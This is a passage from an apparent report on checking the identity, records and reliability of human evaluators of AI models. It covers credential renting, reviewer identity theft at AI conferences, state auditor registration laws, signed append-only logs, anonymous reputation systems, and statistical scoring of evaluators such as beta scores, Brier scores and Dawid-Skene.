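Limiting each person to one vote per site makes renting credentials considerably harder. An outsider who wants six votes on the panel has to find six people with credentials, and any of them might report the offer. Frequent renewal also helps, because a renter who needs the holder's cooperation every month has to keep paying for it. The price will also depend on what else the credential does. Many people might lend a stranger a login they use only for voting on chatbots, but few would lend one that also opens their bank account.

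Privacy makes it harder to detect rented credentials. A bank can notice a card being used in two countries within an hour, but the issuer of an unlinkable credential can't see where anyone uses it. Sites have to look for suspicious behaviour themselves, such as several accounts that always vote alike within a few minutes of each other. Honest evaluators can also vote alike, so this pattern is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the credentials are rented.

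### Vouching and stolen reputations

Small professional communities often rely on vouching, where an existing member confirms that a newcomer is real and competent. Vouching takes little effort, requires no documents and can carry information that no official register holds, such as whether a toxicologist's colleagues trust her work. But it excludes capable people who know nobody in the group, and it fails when members vouch for accomplices. A few dishonest members can quickly multiply this way, as Douceur's argument about strangers shows.

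Dishonest researchers have used other people's reputations at AI conferences without asking anyone to vouch for them. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok et al., 2025) describes 94 reviewer profiles with false identities. Staff at OpenReview, a non-profit platform that handles reviewing for most leading AI conferences, found the profiles in investigations between February and April 2024 and again in April 2025.

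The fraud exploited the way conferences recruit reviewers. A dishonest researcher signed up under the name of a real scientist, giving that scientist's employer and publications but an email address that the researcher controlled. The organisers looked at the publications and accepted the reviewer as qualified. The researcher then tried to get their own papers to review, either by "bidding" (telling the conference which submissions they would like) or by adjusting the false profile so that the matching software would assign those papers to it. If this worked, the researcher gave their own work a favourable review. Some created several false profiles to improve their chances. AI conferences accept only about 15–25% of submissions, so a favourable review is valuable.

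All 94 profiles had passed an email check in which the holder clicked on a link sent to the address. Accepting only institutional addresses would not have stopped them, because 92 of the addresses belonged to reputable universities and the other two to defunct institutions with academic domains. Many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses, so someone with access to one account could make an address that looked like a colleague's. ORCID, a widely used researcher identifier system, would not have proved the profiles genuine either, because it neither verifies who its users are nor prevents duplicates.

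Investigators caught 94 false profiles, but Shah and colleagues do not estimate how many went undetected. Some conferences need thousands of reviewers within days, which leaves little time to check anyone. Many organisers also import the previous year's reviewers, so an undetected impostor gets invited back. In a reputation layer, the same impostor would return with a longer track record and perhaps a higher weight.

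Shah and colleagues recommend tying the qualification to the account. A platform can check that the reviewer's past papers came from the same account or email address as the new review, or ask the reviewer to log in through an identifier already attached to those papers. An impostor can copy a list of publications but would have to break into the account that submitted them. For newcomers, who have no such history, they suggest vouching with consequences that spread through the network, so that a member who vouches for an impostor also loses standing. They also advise platforms to search regularly for duplicate profiles and examine profiles created just before a deadline, and universities to watch for aliases that resemble someone else's name.

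### Licences and registers for auditors

A licensing board confirms a professional's name, education and examination results, and can withdraw the licence for misconduct. Looking up a licence takes the organiser almost no effort, because the applicant and the board have already done the work. But anyone can copy a name from a public register, so the organiser still has to confirm that the applicant is the person listed. Requiring a licence also excludes good evaluators in fields that have no established one, which still include testing AI systems for dangerous abilities.

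When the evaluator is a company, identity includes who owns it and who does the work. Under California's AB 1405, which deals with the company itself, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered" audit from January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to the text on CalMatters, the auditor must give its business name and contact details, the laws under which it audits, any certifications it holds and a description of its services. It must also file its standard operating procedure, with the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. It must report material changes within 90 days.

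The list leaves out the firm's owners and the individuals who carry out its audits. One owner could therefore register two firms that appear independent, and a firm the agency removes could return under a new name. The agency may write further regulations, which could close this gap. The law also does not require an examination before registration. The agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement, so a registration number shows only that the firm has filed its papers and that the public has somewhere to send complaints.

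AB 1405 sets competence and independence requirements for the audit work itself. The people assigned to an audit must collectively have the skills it requires, including specialist expertise. An auditor may not assess systems it helped design or run, and may not have any interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest. Anyone who had a material role in the matter under audit as an employee of the developer must wait 12 months before auditing it. Nobody may seek or accept a job with the developer while working on the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have extended that ban for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature dropped the extension, so an auditor can now start work for the developer soon after signing the report.

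Licensed accountants can meet these standards by following their own profession's rules, which require competence and due care. But the licensing board examines people in accountancy, so an organiser should not treat the licence as evidence that someone can assess the safety of an AI model.

Illinois's SB 315 instead requires the audit report to name the audit's staff, describe any conflicts of interest among them, and explain how the audit firm manages those conflicts. The Illinois General Assembly text applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its section on audits does not create a register or name a body that approves auditors in advance, so the developer is the first to decide whether a firm has the "demonstrated competence" the law requires. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to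 Regulate Frontier AI* reports the same competence test in the enacted law.

Outsiders will be able to check that decision only in part. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it and send copies to the state, but may first remove material to protect trade secrets or security. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. The first Illinois audits can begin in January 2028, a year before California's register opens.

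California's other law, SB 813, comes closest to checking evaluators' competence before they start work. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) creates a status called independent verification organisation, for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must set the application requirements and the criteria for granting the status by January 2028. Applicants must submit their qualifications, their proposed tests and methods, and documents that let the agency verify their claims. The agency must consider whether they employ people with enough technical expertise and whether they are free of the developer's control. As under the Illinois law, their pay may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending the status for faults such as false statements in an application, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. Each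 organisation must report any changes in its funding annually.

Hiring one of these organisations is voluntary, and a court may treat an audit under the law's standards as relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write both minimum and advanced safety standards for auditors to apply. The final law leaves the agency to judge the auditors without such a commission to define what a safe system is. The committee also quotes a proposal from Anthropic, which would itself have to undergo such reviews. The proposal would require evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer and to publish their own opinion of the developer's risk report, including whether its redactions were justified.

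Neither California law lets the state assign the auditor, so auditors there will also depend on developers for repeat business.

### Matching the check to the stakes

A rough calculation helps an organiser decide how strict to be. If an outsider needs *k* false accounts to change a result, and each costs *c*, the attack costs *k* × *c*. The check is too weak if changing the result is worth more than that. On the panel of five, *k* is never more than six, so each false identity has to be very expensive. In a poll with a margin of 80,000 votes, even ten-cent accounts would cost about $8,000, and the organiser would have a better chance of noticing so many newcomers. Small groups therefore need the strictest checks and are also best able to carry them out.

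The calculation omits honest people who don't take part because of the check. Requiring a passport for a public vote could reduce the number of false accounts, but it could also exclude poor, young or cautious voters and make the result less representative. The table below suggests the least intrusive check that seems adequate for each kind of judgement.

| Judgement | What a false evaluator could gain | Suitable check | What can still go wrong |
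|---|---|---|---|
| Public feedback that a developer treats as a hint | Very little | Phone or email, with a limit on votes per account | Extra accounts cost about ten cents each |
| Public votes behind a well-known ranking | Publicity and sales for a model | A personhood credential from one agreed issuer | Holders rent out credentials or let software vote for them |
| Paid ratings used to train a model | Wages for careless work, or influence over the model | Document and face check, with one payment account per rater | Raters pass the work to someone else or to a chatbot |
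| Expert tests for dangerous abilities | Access to an unreleased model, or a chance to hide a danger | In-person check or confirmation from the employer, plus a login tied to earlier work | A real expert misjudges an unfamiliar model |
| A small panel that decides on release | A decisive vote | In-person check, with members declaring their interests to the organiser | Members share the same training and make the same mistake |
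| An audit required by law | Legal protection for an unsafe developer | Public registration of the firm, its owners and its staff, with a state check of competence and independence | The auditor wants the developer to hire it again |

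## Tying each judgement to its author

An identity check establishes who may judge, but the organiser also needs a record of who judged what. An ordinary database with a column for the evaluator's name is enough if everyone trusts whoever runs it. If they don't, they may worry that the organiser will quietly change a verdict after a model turns out to be dangerous, or that an evaluator will deny casting an embarrassing vote. Digital signatures and append-only logs make it possible to detect either act.

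### What a record contains

When a member of the panel of five votes that the answer about drug doses breaks the rule, a sound record of that vote contains:

- a fingerprint of the item, which is a hash of the question and answer exactly as the member saw them;
- the version of the model that wrote the answer, with its settings, because a developer may update a model without changing its name;
- the version of the rubric, the written rule that the member applied;
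- the verdict;
- the time;
- the member's identifier, which may be a name or a pseudonym;
- the member's digital signature over everything above.

Changing one digit of the dose would change the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different answer with the same hash. Recording the rubric version protects the evaluator, because if the organiser later allows doses that appear on the packet, a verdict that was correct under the old rule could look like a mistake.

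A fingerprint also lets the organiser publish the record while keeping the answer confidential, for example when the developer hasn't released the model. If the answer is short, an outsider can hash a guess such as "take 400 mg" and see whether it matches. The organiser can prevent this by adding a long random number to the item before hashing it, and giving that number only to people who are allowed to check.

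### Signing, checking and storing

To sign the vote, the member's software puts the fields in a fixed order, hashes them and combines the result with the member's secret key. A checker uses the member's public key to test whether the signature fits the record, and the test fails if anyone has changed even one character. The checker also hashes the stored answer and compares it with the fingerprint, to confirm that this is the answer the member judged. The checker then looks up whether the organiser had registered that public key to that member when the vote took place. Without this step, an outsider could create a new key, claim it belonged to the member and sign anything.

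Signatures reveal altered records but not deleted ones. For that, the organiser needs an append-only log, in which each entry depends on the one before. If *r*ᵢ is the *i*-th record and *H* is the hash function, the log computes

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ),

where ‖ means joining the two strings. If the organiser removes or edits record 3, then *h*₃ changes, and so does every later value. Anyone who wrote down *h*₁₀₀₀ beforehand can recompute the chain and see that it no longer matches.

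The organiser could also recompute the whole chain after an edit, so the protection depends on outsiders having copies of the latest value. The organiser might send it to all evaluators every evening. Outsiders should compare their copies with one another, because a dishonest organiser could keep two logs and show one to the evaluators and the other to a regulator.

In a long chain, confirming that one record is present means recomputing every hash after it. Large logs avoid this by using a Merkle tree, which hashes records in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and so on until a single value remains. To confirm that a record is in the tree, a checker needs only one neighbouring hash from each level, or about 20 hashes for a million records.

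The organiser can still leave a judgement out of the log. To guard against this, evaluators can ask for a signed receipt in which the organiser promises to add the judgement by a certain time. If it never appears there, the receipt is evidence against the organiser. Corrections go in as new entries that refer to the old ones. Because nobody can remove an entry unnoticed, evaluators' names belong in a separate file, which the organiser can erase when privacy law requires it.

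### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature shows that someone or something with access to the secret key signed this record, but not that the panel member looked at the answer. A script could sign a hundred verdicts in a second, and faulty or malicious software could display one answer while signing the fingerprint of another. The organiser can log how long each answer was on the screen, but a member can leave an answer open without reading it.

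The signature also does not show that the member understood the answer. The organiser can learn something about that from gold items and later re-checks, but only over many judgements.

A signature also can't show that the member was free to refuse. An auditor whose manager insists on a clean report produces the same signature as one who believes the report. Signing can even make pressure easier to apply, because someone who buys a vote can use the signed record to confirm that they got it. Political elections use secret ballots partly to deny buyers this proof. Even if a panel doesn't publish its verdicts, a member can save a copy of their own signed record and show it to a buyer.

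### Two legal models

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had rules for signed electronic records since August 1997. Part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) sets out when the agency will treat electronic records and signatures as equivalent to paper ones. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. The last requirement would be useful in AI evaluation, since "I have read this report" and "I agree that the model is safe" are different claims.

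Under Part 11, an organisation must verify a person's identity before giving them an electronic signature, and may never reassign that signature to anyone else. It must link each signature to its record so that nobody can transfer it to another record by ordinary means. A time-stamped audit trail must record every change without hiding what the record said before. Part 11 does not always require cryptography. Where the people responsible for the records also control access to the system, an identification code and a password can serve as the signature, provided that anyone else would need an accomplice to use it.

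Part 11 applies to electronic records that FDA regulations require and to electronic submissions under two health statutes. It would normally not cover a panel that rates a chatbot's advice for the chatbot's developer. The rules were still in force in August 2026, according to *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations.

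The EU's AI Act has a narrower rule for people who check an AI system's output. It covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd and matches it against a database. The European Commission's *Article 14* bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it (paragraph 5). The Commission's *Article 12* requires the system to be able to log who those people were (paragraph 3(d)), as well as when it was in use, which database it searched and which input produced the match.

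The two people need not be independent of each other. A recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The two-person rule also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, wherever EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. Those are some of the most likely uses of the technology. Where the exception applies, there is presumably no second checker to record in the log.

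Neither article applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the original date as 2 August 2026.

A log of names is also weak evidence that two people really checked, because two officers who accept whatever the software proposes would still satisfy the logging rule. Article 14 warns of this tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which is called automation bias.

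### Keeping a record without a public name

Under both legal models, anyone who inspects the record can identify the evaluator. Many evaluators, such as experts who criticise developers, need more protection. In the simplest arrangement, a trusted operator gives each evaluator a pseudonym and keeps the list matching pseudonyms to people. The operator can then score evaluators, ban them and recognise any who return after a ban. Outsiders see only the pseudonyms, but the evaluators depend entirely on the operator's honesty and security.

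Site-specific pseudonyms, like those of personhood credentials, reduce this dependence, and the same method works for any context, such as one panel or one vote. Suppose Ana, a toxicologist, has a secret number *s* on her phone. An issuer has certified *s* without seeing it. When she votes in a context *c*, the phone computes a pseudonym

*P* = *F*(*s*, *c*),

where *F* is a one-way function. The same secret and context always give the same pseudonym, while different contexts give pseudonyms that look unrelated. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the site that *P* comes from a certified secret without revealing the secret or the certificate. Without the proof, Ana could invent a new secret for every vote.

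Ana votes on the drug-dose answer under the pseudonym 7f3a. An hour later she votes on it again, hoping to be counted twice. Her phone can only produce 7f3a in the panel's context, so the panel keeps one vote. That evening she votes on a public ranking site, where her pseudonym is c91e.

| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Ana qualified for a credential | Where she uses it, or whether she does |
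| Panel | 7f3a has a valid credential and voted twice on one answer | Ana's name and her vote on the ranking site |
| Ranking site | c91e has a valid credential and voted once | Ana's name and her votes on the panel |
| All three, pooling their records | The verdicts and times under both pseudonyms, and any network addresses the sites kept | Whether 7f3a and c91e are the same person, unless something like a shared network address suggests it |

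If one context covers all the panel's work, 7f3a builds up a track record, but anyone with access to the records can follow everything 7f3a has judged. If each answer has its own context, the panel still catches double votes, but Ana appears as a newcomer every time, so she never earns a higher weight. As a compromise, the panel can change pseudonyms every few months and carry each score over to the new pseudonym.

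An evaluator can use an anonymous credential to prove that her score is above a threshold without revealing the score. For example, if the organisation that keeps the scores signs a statement that the holder's score is 94, an evaluator called Ana can later prove that she has a signed score above 90 without showing the statement. The statement needs an expiry date, because otherwise Ana could keep using it after a run of bad judgements.

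### Penalising someone nobody can name

Anonymity makes it harder to punish bad judgement. By the time a verdict turns out to be wrong, its author may have a new pseudonym and no reason to come forward to accept a lower score. *Privacy-Preserving Reputation Systems* (Gurtler and Goldberg, 2021) surveys 42 designs from 2003 to 2019, several of which try to solve this problem.

In one protocol, a user who cheats reveals the secret key to their long-term identity. This works for offences that can be defined mathematically, such as spending the same reputation point twice, but it wouldn't work for a careless verdict, because that breaks no rule of the protocol.

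AnonRep, a 2016 design for online forums, lets users post under short-lived pseudonyms with their reputations attached. Several servers periodically shuffle the pseudonyms, and each proves that it shuffled correctly. Scores follow their owners through the shuffle, so users can't escape a bad score by waiting for a new pseudonym. Readers vote on posts with linkable ring signatures, which show that a group member signed without showing which one, but reveal when the same member votes twice on a post. The guarantees hold if at least one server is honest. For AI oversight, a developer, a regulator and a consumer group could each run a server, and evaluators would be protected unless all three colluded.

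AnonRep suits a forum, where readers react quickly, but it may take months to discover that a judgement about an AI model was wrong. zk-promises, a more recent cryptographic design, allows for such delays. The evaluator's own device stores their score and any bans, and zero-knowledge proofs ensure that the device changes them only as the rules allow. The evaluator submits a one-time ticket with each judgement. If the judgement later proves wrong, the organiser posts a penalty against that ticket on a public board. Before the evaluator can vote again, their device must prove that it has recently checked the board and applied any penalties. The organiser never learns whose score fell. The design still needs an issuer that limits each person to one credential.

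### What the designs give up

Gurtler and Goldberg distinguish four kinds of privacy. A system can hide who cast a vote, hide that two votes came from the same person, let people use a reputation repeatedly without anyone linking the uses, and hide the exact score. AnonRep offers all four, but most designs give up some of them or restrict how they calculate scores.

The earliest designs treat reputation points as coins that users give one another. These designs hide scores well but make it difficult to take points away, which is a serious defect in a layer that has to mark down evaluators who are often wrong. Another approach turns each endorsement into a special signature that the recipient keeps and uses to prove their reputation. It can run without a trusted operator after setup, but endorsements are hard to withdraw.

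Other designs let several people combine their ratings of someone without revealing any single rating. They can give trusted raters more weight, but the raters usually have to be online, and the person they rate has to keep a fixed pseudonym so that everyone knows who is being rated. The most widely studied designs issue a ticket for each transaction, which lets its holder submit one rating. These can support many scoring rules and kinds of privacy, but often require people to trust a central operator more. Versions that replace the operator with a public log, such as a blockchain, have had trouble protecting the person being rated.

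A layer that weights anonymous evaluators needs to let them use their reputations without anyone being able to link one use to another, and to give more weight to votes from evaluators with good reputations. Only two of the 42 systems surveyed did both, and both relied heavily on a trusted operator. The survey ends in 2019, and newer tools such as zk-promises may make the combination easier. For a panel of five, though, a trusted operator with well-protected records is probably the better choice, because everyone involved can understand how it works.

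### How anonymous evaluators get identified

An unusual score can identify its owner. If only one evaluator has a score of 97, anyone can recognise her even after she changes pseudonym. Some surveyed systems publish rounded scores so that several people always share each value. Another makes users wait for a new pseudonym until enough others want one too. Rounding makes the weights less precise, and waiting leaves people exposed for longer. An evaluator who proves only that her score is above 95 also has little anonymity if just three people qualify. The organiser should therefore set a few thresholds that many evaluators pass, rather than let each evaluator choose one.

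Written reasons are harder to disguise. In a small field, colleagues may recognise a reviewer from a favourite phrase or a habit of recommending the same papers. Software can also compare an anonymous comment with many people's public writing, without any help from the operator. The organiser can publish a paraphrase and keep the signed original private, though the paraphrase may change the meaning. Publishing only the verdict is safer when readers don't need the reasons.

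Sometimes the operator leaks the names. On 27 November 2025, someone told the organisers of ICLR, a major AI conference, about a flaw in OpenReview's programming interface, which software uses to request data from the platform. The flaw exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a paper. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but ICLR (2025) reports that people had already copied details of more than 10,000 submissions, or 45% of the conference's total, and circulated them online. One person posted comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. Outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The leak also affected other conferences, according to NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct*. The organisers of another conference, ACL, threatened multi-year bans for anyone who used or shared the names.

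The flaw had existed for about three weeks, since reviewers began discussing papers with authors, so ICLR could not tell which changes of opinion were honest. It restored all reviews and scores to their pre-discussion state and gave every paper a new area chair. This was possible only because earlier versions of the reviews still existed, which is a practical reason never to overwrite a judgement. The reset also discarded score changes that reviewers had made for good reasons, although the new area chairs could still read the discussion. In its retrospective, ICLR found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the approach had worked. This is weak evidence, because tampering with a few hundred papers might barely affect a trend across 13,763 decisions.

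An attack on another reviewing platform did less damage to anonymity. HotCRP's *Security notice 202601* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker download about 500 papers submitted to a security conference, but not the names of their authors or reviewers. An operator can help keep names private in an attack by storing them separately from judgements and giving access only to the few people who need them, for example to check for conflicts of interest.

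### Lost keys, revocation and appeals

An evaluator who loses a secret key can no longer prove that a track record is theirs. If the operator knows who they are, it can repeat the identity check and attach the record to a new key. The Code of Federal Regulations requires organisations to do something similar by cancelling a lost or stolen device and issuing a replacement under strict controls.

Replacement is riskier when pseudonyms come from a secret that only the holder knows. If Ana loses her phone and the issuer certifies a new secret, she gets a new pseudonym in every context. The panel can't link her new pseudonym to her old one, 7f3a, so she could vote again on an answer she had already judged, or falsely claim to have lost her phone to drop a bad record. The issuer can discourage this by delaying replacements until current votes have closed, and evaluators can avoid needing a replacement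 by keeping a secure backup of the secret.

If an evaluator's key is stolen, the organiser has to decide which signatures to trust. The thief can write any date into a record, so the log should add its own timestamp when the record arrives. The organiser can then accept entries logged before the theft and examine later ones, as long as it can establish roughly when the theft took place.

Issuers also revoke credentials for other reasons, such as fraud or the loss of a professional licence. To preserve anonymity, the issuer can publish a coded list of valid credentials, and each holder proves that theirs is on the list without revealing which one it is. Revocation stops future votes, but the organiser still has to decide what to do about past ones. A doctor who loses a licence for misconduct in 2027 may have judged drug doses well in 2026. Since the old verdicts remain in the log, the organiser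 can calculate the result with and without them before deciding.

Evaluators need a way to appeal, because the organiser's answer to a gold item may be wrong. Ana can show that a disputed judgement is hers without giving her name by signing the appeal with the key she used to sign the judgement. If she wins, the organiser adds a correction to the log and recalculates her score. Appeals against revocation matter more when many sites accept the same credential, because an issuer that wrongly revokes it shuts the evaluator out of all of them.

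## Scoring an evaluator's track record

A log records what each evaluator decided. To turn it into a track record, the organiser has to find out which decisions were right. The organiser knows the right answer in some cases before anyone votes, but in others learns it a year later or not at all.

### Gold items

An organiser who knows some answers in advance can mix those gold items into the ordinary work and count how many each evaluator gets right. The count is most useful when the answers are clear-cut. Suppose a rater reads a fraction θ of cases carefully and guesses between two answers at random on the rest. On an item that every careful reader gets right, the rater is right with probability θ + (1 − θ)/2, so a rater who scores 80% is probably reading about 60% of cases. On an item where careful readers split evenly, every rater is right half the time whatever their θ, so the organiser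 learns nothing about it.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that gold items need answers that are certain and must look like the ordinary work. Few choices between two language model replies have a certain answer, because sensible people prefer different replies. Liu and colleagues therefore used a reward model, software trained to predict what people prefer, to find the pairs with the most confident predictions. In the most confident tenth of pairs, the prediction matched the human choice more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they tried. The researchers suggest that experts check the selected pairs.

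They also ran an experiment with 90 annotators recruited through Prolific. Some gold items looked like ordinary pairs, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who failed a gold item did worse on the rest of the work than those who passed them all, and this gap was larger for the ordinary-looking items.

Gold items of this kind mainly measure attention, so a rater can pass all of them and still misjudge a difficult answer about drug doses. The items can also reproduce the reward model's errors. If the model wrongly favours long replies, a rater who correctly marks down a padded reply will fail the item.

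Raters also adapt to the test. Liu and colleagues analysed a contract that pays a bonus to anyone who passes. A rater who expects a reliable test can save effort by working only just hard enough to pass, and close to the pass mark luck still matters. Adding gold items therefore removes luck from the result more slowly than it would if raters' effort were fixed. Under the best contract that still gets the effort the organiser wants, the variance of the result falls only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of gold items. Going from 25 items to 100 cuts it by a little more than half. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred items, since the organiser pays for a judgement it already has on each one.

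### From a count to a score

Nine right out of 10 and 90 right out of 100 are both 90%, but the longer record is much stronger evidence. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula that takes this into account. For an evaluator with *r* right and *s* wrong judgements, the score is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

The extra terms come from assuming, before any evidence, that every level of accuracy is equally likely. A newcomer scores 1/2, and the score moves towards the evaluator's observed accuracy as the record grows. The evaluator with 9 out of 10 scores 10/12, or 0.83, and the one with 90 out of 100 scores 91/102, or 0.89.

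The name comes from the beta distribution, which gives the probability of each possible level of accuracy after a given record. The distribution shows the difference between the two evaluators more clearly than their scores do. The chance that an evaluator's true accuracy is below 80% is about one in three after 9 correct judgments out of 10, but less than one in a hundred after 90 out of 100. An organiser who needs at least 80% accuracy should look at this probability as well as the score.

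### Probabilities and ranges

Experts often give a probability instead of a verdict. One might say there is a 70% chance that a model could help a novice make a toxin. A scoring rule is proper if experts get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score has this property. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. An expert who believes 70% and reports *q* can expect a penalty of

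0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*².

Suppose an expert believes an event has a 70% chance of happening and reports a probability *q*. The expected squared-error penalty is 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*², which is smallest at *q* = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Claiming certainty raises it to 0.30. If the organiser did not square the errors, the expected penalty would be 0.7 − 0.4*q*, which is smallest at *q* = 1, so experts could improve their expected scores by claiming a certainty they do not have.

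Roger Cooke's classical model scores experts on the ranges they give for quantities, such as how many people a failure would harm. For each question, experts give the three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. They do this for the questions that matter and for calibration questions, which come from the same field and have answers the organiser can check.

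With 20 calibration questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true value below their lowest figure, nine in each of the two middle intervals and one above the highest. The calibration score compares these expected shares, *p*ᵢ, with the observed shares, *s*ᵢ. It starts from the quantity

2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ),

where *N* is the number of questions, and converts it into a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with 2, 8, 8 and 2 true values in the four intervals scores about 0.62. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are so narrow that the counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, scores about 0.0001.

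An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the classical model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which covers a World Health Organization study of disease from food, explains that this score changes slowly and that a factor of two is already a very noticeable difference. The model multiplies the two scores. Even with twice the information score, the overconfident expert above would get a tiny fraction of the other expert's combined score. Experts below a calibration threshold get no weight.

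Experts do best under this combined score in the long run by stating their real beliefs, according to *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level ..."*. The commentary also corrects a claim that an earlier sea-level study weighted experts by their own confidence. The study asked experts to rate themselves but did not use the answers.

The method takes a lot of preparation, because someone has to find about 20 suitable questions for each field. Hanea and Nane call it fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. The choice of accuracy measure also matters. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) applied five measures to 6,864 expert estimates from 49 studies and found that the measures behaved differently, so an organiser should choose one before seeing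 whom it favours.

### Answers that arrive late or never

Future events make good calibration questions because experts cannot look up the answers. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal question as one whose true value nobody knows when the experts answer but which should become known afterwards. For example, an organiser could ask experts to predict how a new model will score on a test that another team finishes next month.

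The same approach helps with questions that will never have an answer. *Expert elicitation* points out that organisers turn to experts where data are missing, so they can rarely check the judgements they care about most. The classical model instead scores experts on related questions that can be checked. But someone who predicts test scores well may predict accidents poorly, and the organiser cannot easily find out.

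Until the outcome is known, a judgement should add nothing to *r* or *s* in the beta formula. Counting it as half right and half wrong would pull the score towards 1/2, so taking on questions that are never settled would lower good evaluators' scores and raise bad ones'. The organiser should also give each question a deadline. "Is this model safe?" stays open indefinitely, whereas "Will anyone report a serious injury from its medical advice within 12 months?" can be answered after a year, although some injuries may go unreported.

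If the panel blocks a model's release on safety grounds, nobody learns whether the model would have caused harm. Evaluators therefore lose points for wrongly approving a model but not for helping to block a harmless one, so they can protect their scores by being cautious. The organiser can reduce this bias by paying for further tests of a random sample of blocked models, but such tests are expensive, and a model may behave differently once the public uses it.

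### Estimating accuracy without any answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. The method starts with a guess at the answers, uses it to estimate each evaluator's accuracy, then uses those accuracies to work out the probable answers, repeating both steps until the results stop changing. Dawid and Skene had medical records in mind, and *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies the method to anaesthetists' ratings of patients and dentists' ratings of teeth.

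The simplest version, which statisticians call the one-coin model, gives each evaluator a single accuracy. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe judge whether each of five answers breaks the rule about drug doses.

| Answer | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Majority | Probability of a violation after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes | no | 0.14 |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes | 0.73 |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no | 0.14 |
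| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.73 |
| 5 | yes | no | no | no | 0.54 |

The algorithm in *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method* (2024) first treats the majority verdict as the truth. Ana agrees with the majority on four answers out of five, so her estimated accuracy is 0.8. Ben and Chloe each agree on three, so theirs is 0.6. The majority found violations in two of the five answers, so the starting probability of a violation is 0.4.

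The method then recalculates the truth. On answer 5, Ana voted "yes" and the others voted "no". If the answer is a violation, Ana was right and the other two were wrong, which gives

0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0512.

If it is not a violation, Ana was wrong and the others were right:

0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0432.

The probability of a violation is 0.0512 / (0.0512 + 0.0432), or 0.54. Ana's vote now narrowly outweighs the other two.

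In the next round, the method replaces the majority verdicts with these probabilities. Ana's estimated accuracy falls to 0.74, and Ben's and Chloe's fall to 0.49, no better than a coin toss. Five answers are far too few to justify rating Ben and Chloe that low.

The full Dawid-Skene model needs even more data because it estimates every kind of mistake separately. It can distinguish an evaluator who misses violations from one who raises false alarms, but on a five-point scale it has to estimate 25 error rates for each evaluator. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) measured the effect by combining five AI judges' ratings of news summaries and comparing the results with human experts' ratings. With all 1,600 summaries, the correlation was 0.555 for Dawid-Skene and 0.521 for a plain average. With only 50 summaries, the advantage almost disappeared, with correlations of 0.529 and 0.526. Ahn's own model, which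 needs only five numbers per judge on a five-point scale, reached 0.550.

With yes-or-no verdicts, even more data would not let the method tell a panel that is usually right from one that is usually wrong, because the votes fit equally well if every answer and every evaluator's accuracy are reversed. Analysts choose between the two versions by assumption. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to AI judges, chooses the one that agrees better with the majority.

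The method also assumes that, for any given true answer, one evaluator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the key assumption. If Ben and Chloe both copy their verdicts from the same chatbot, they will always agree, and the method will treat their agreement as evidence that they are accurate and Ana is not. Even a few gold items would help with both problems, because they show who is right when the evaluators disagree.

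### Paying for informative agreement

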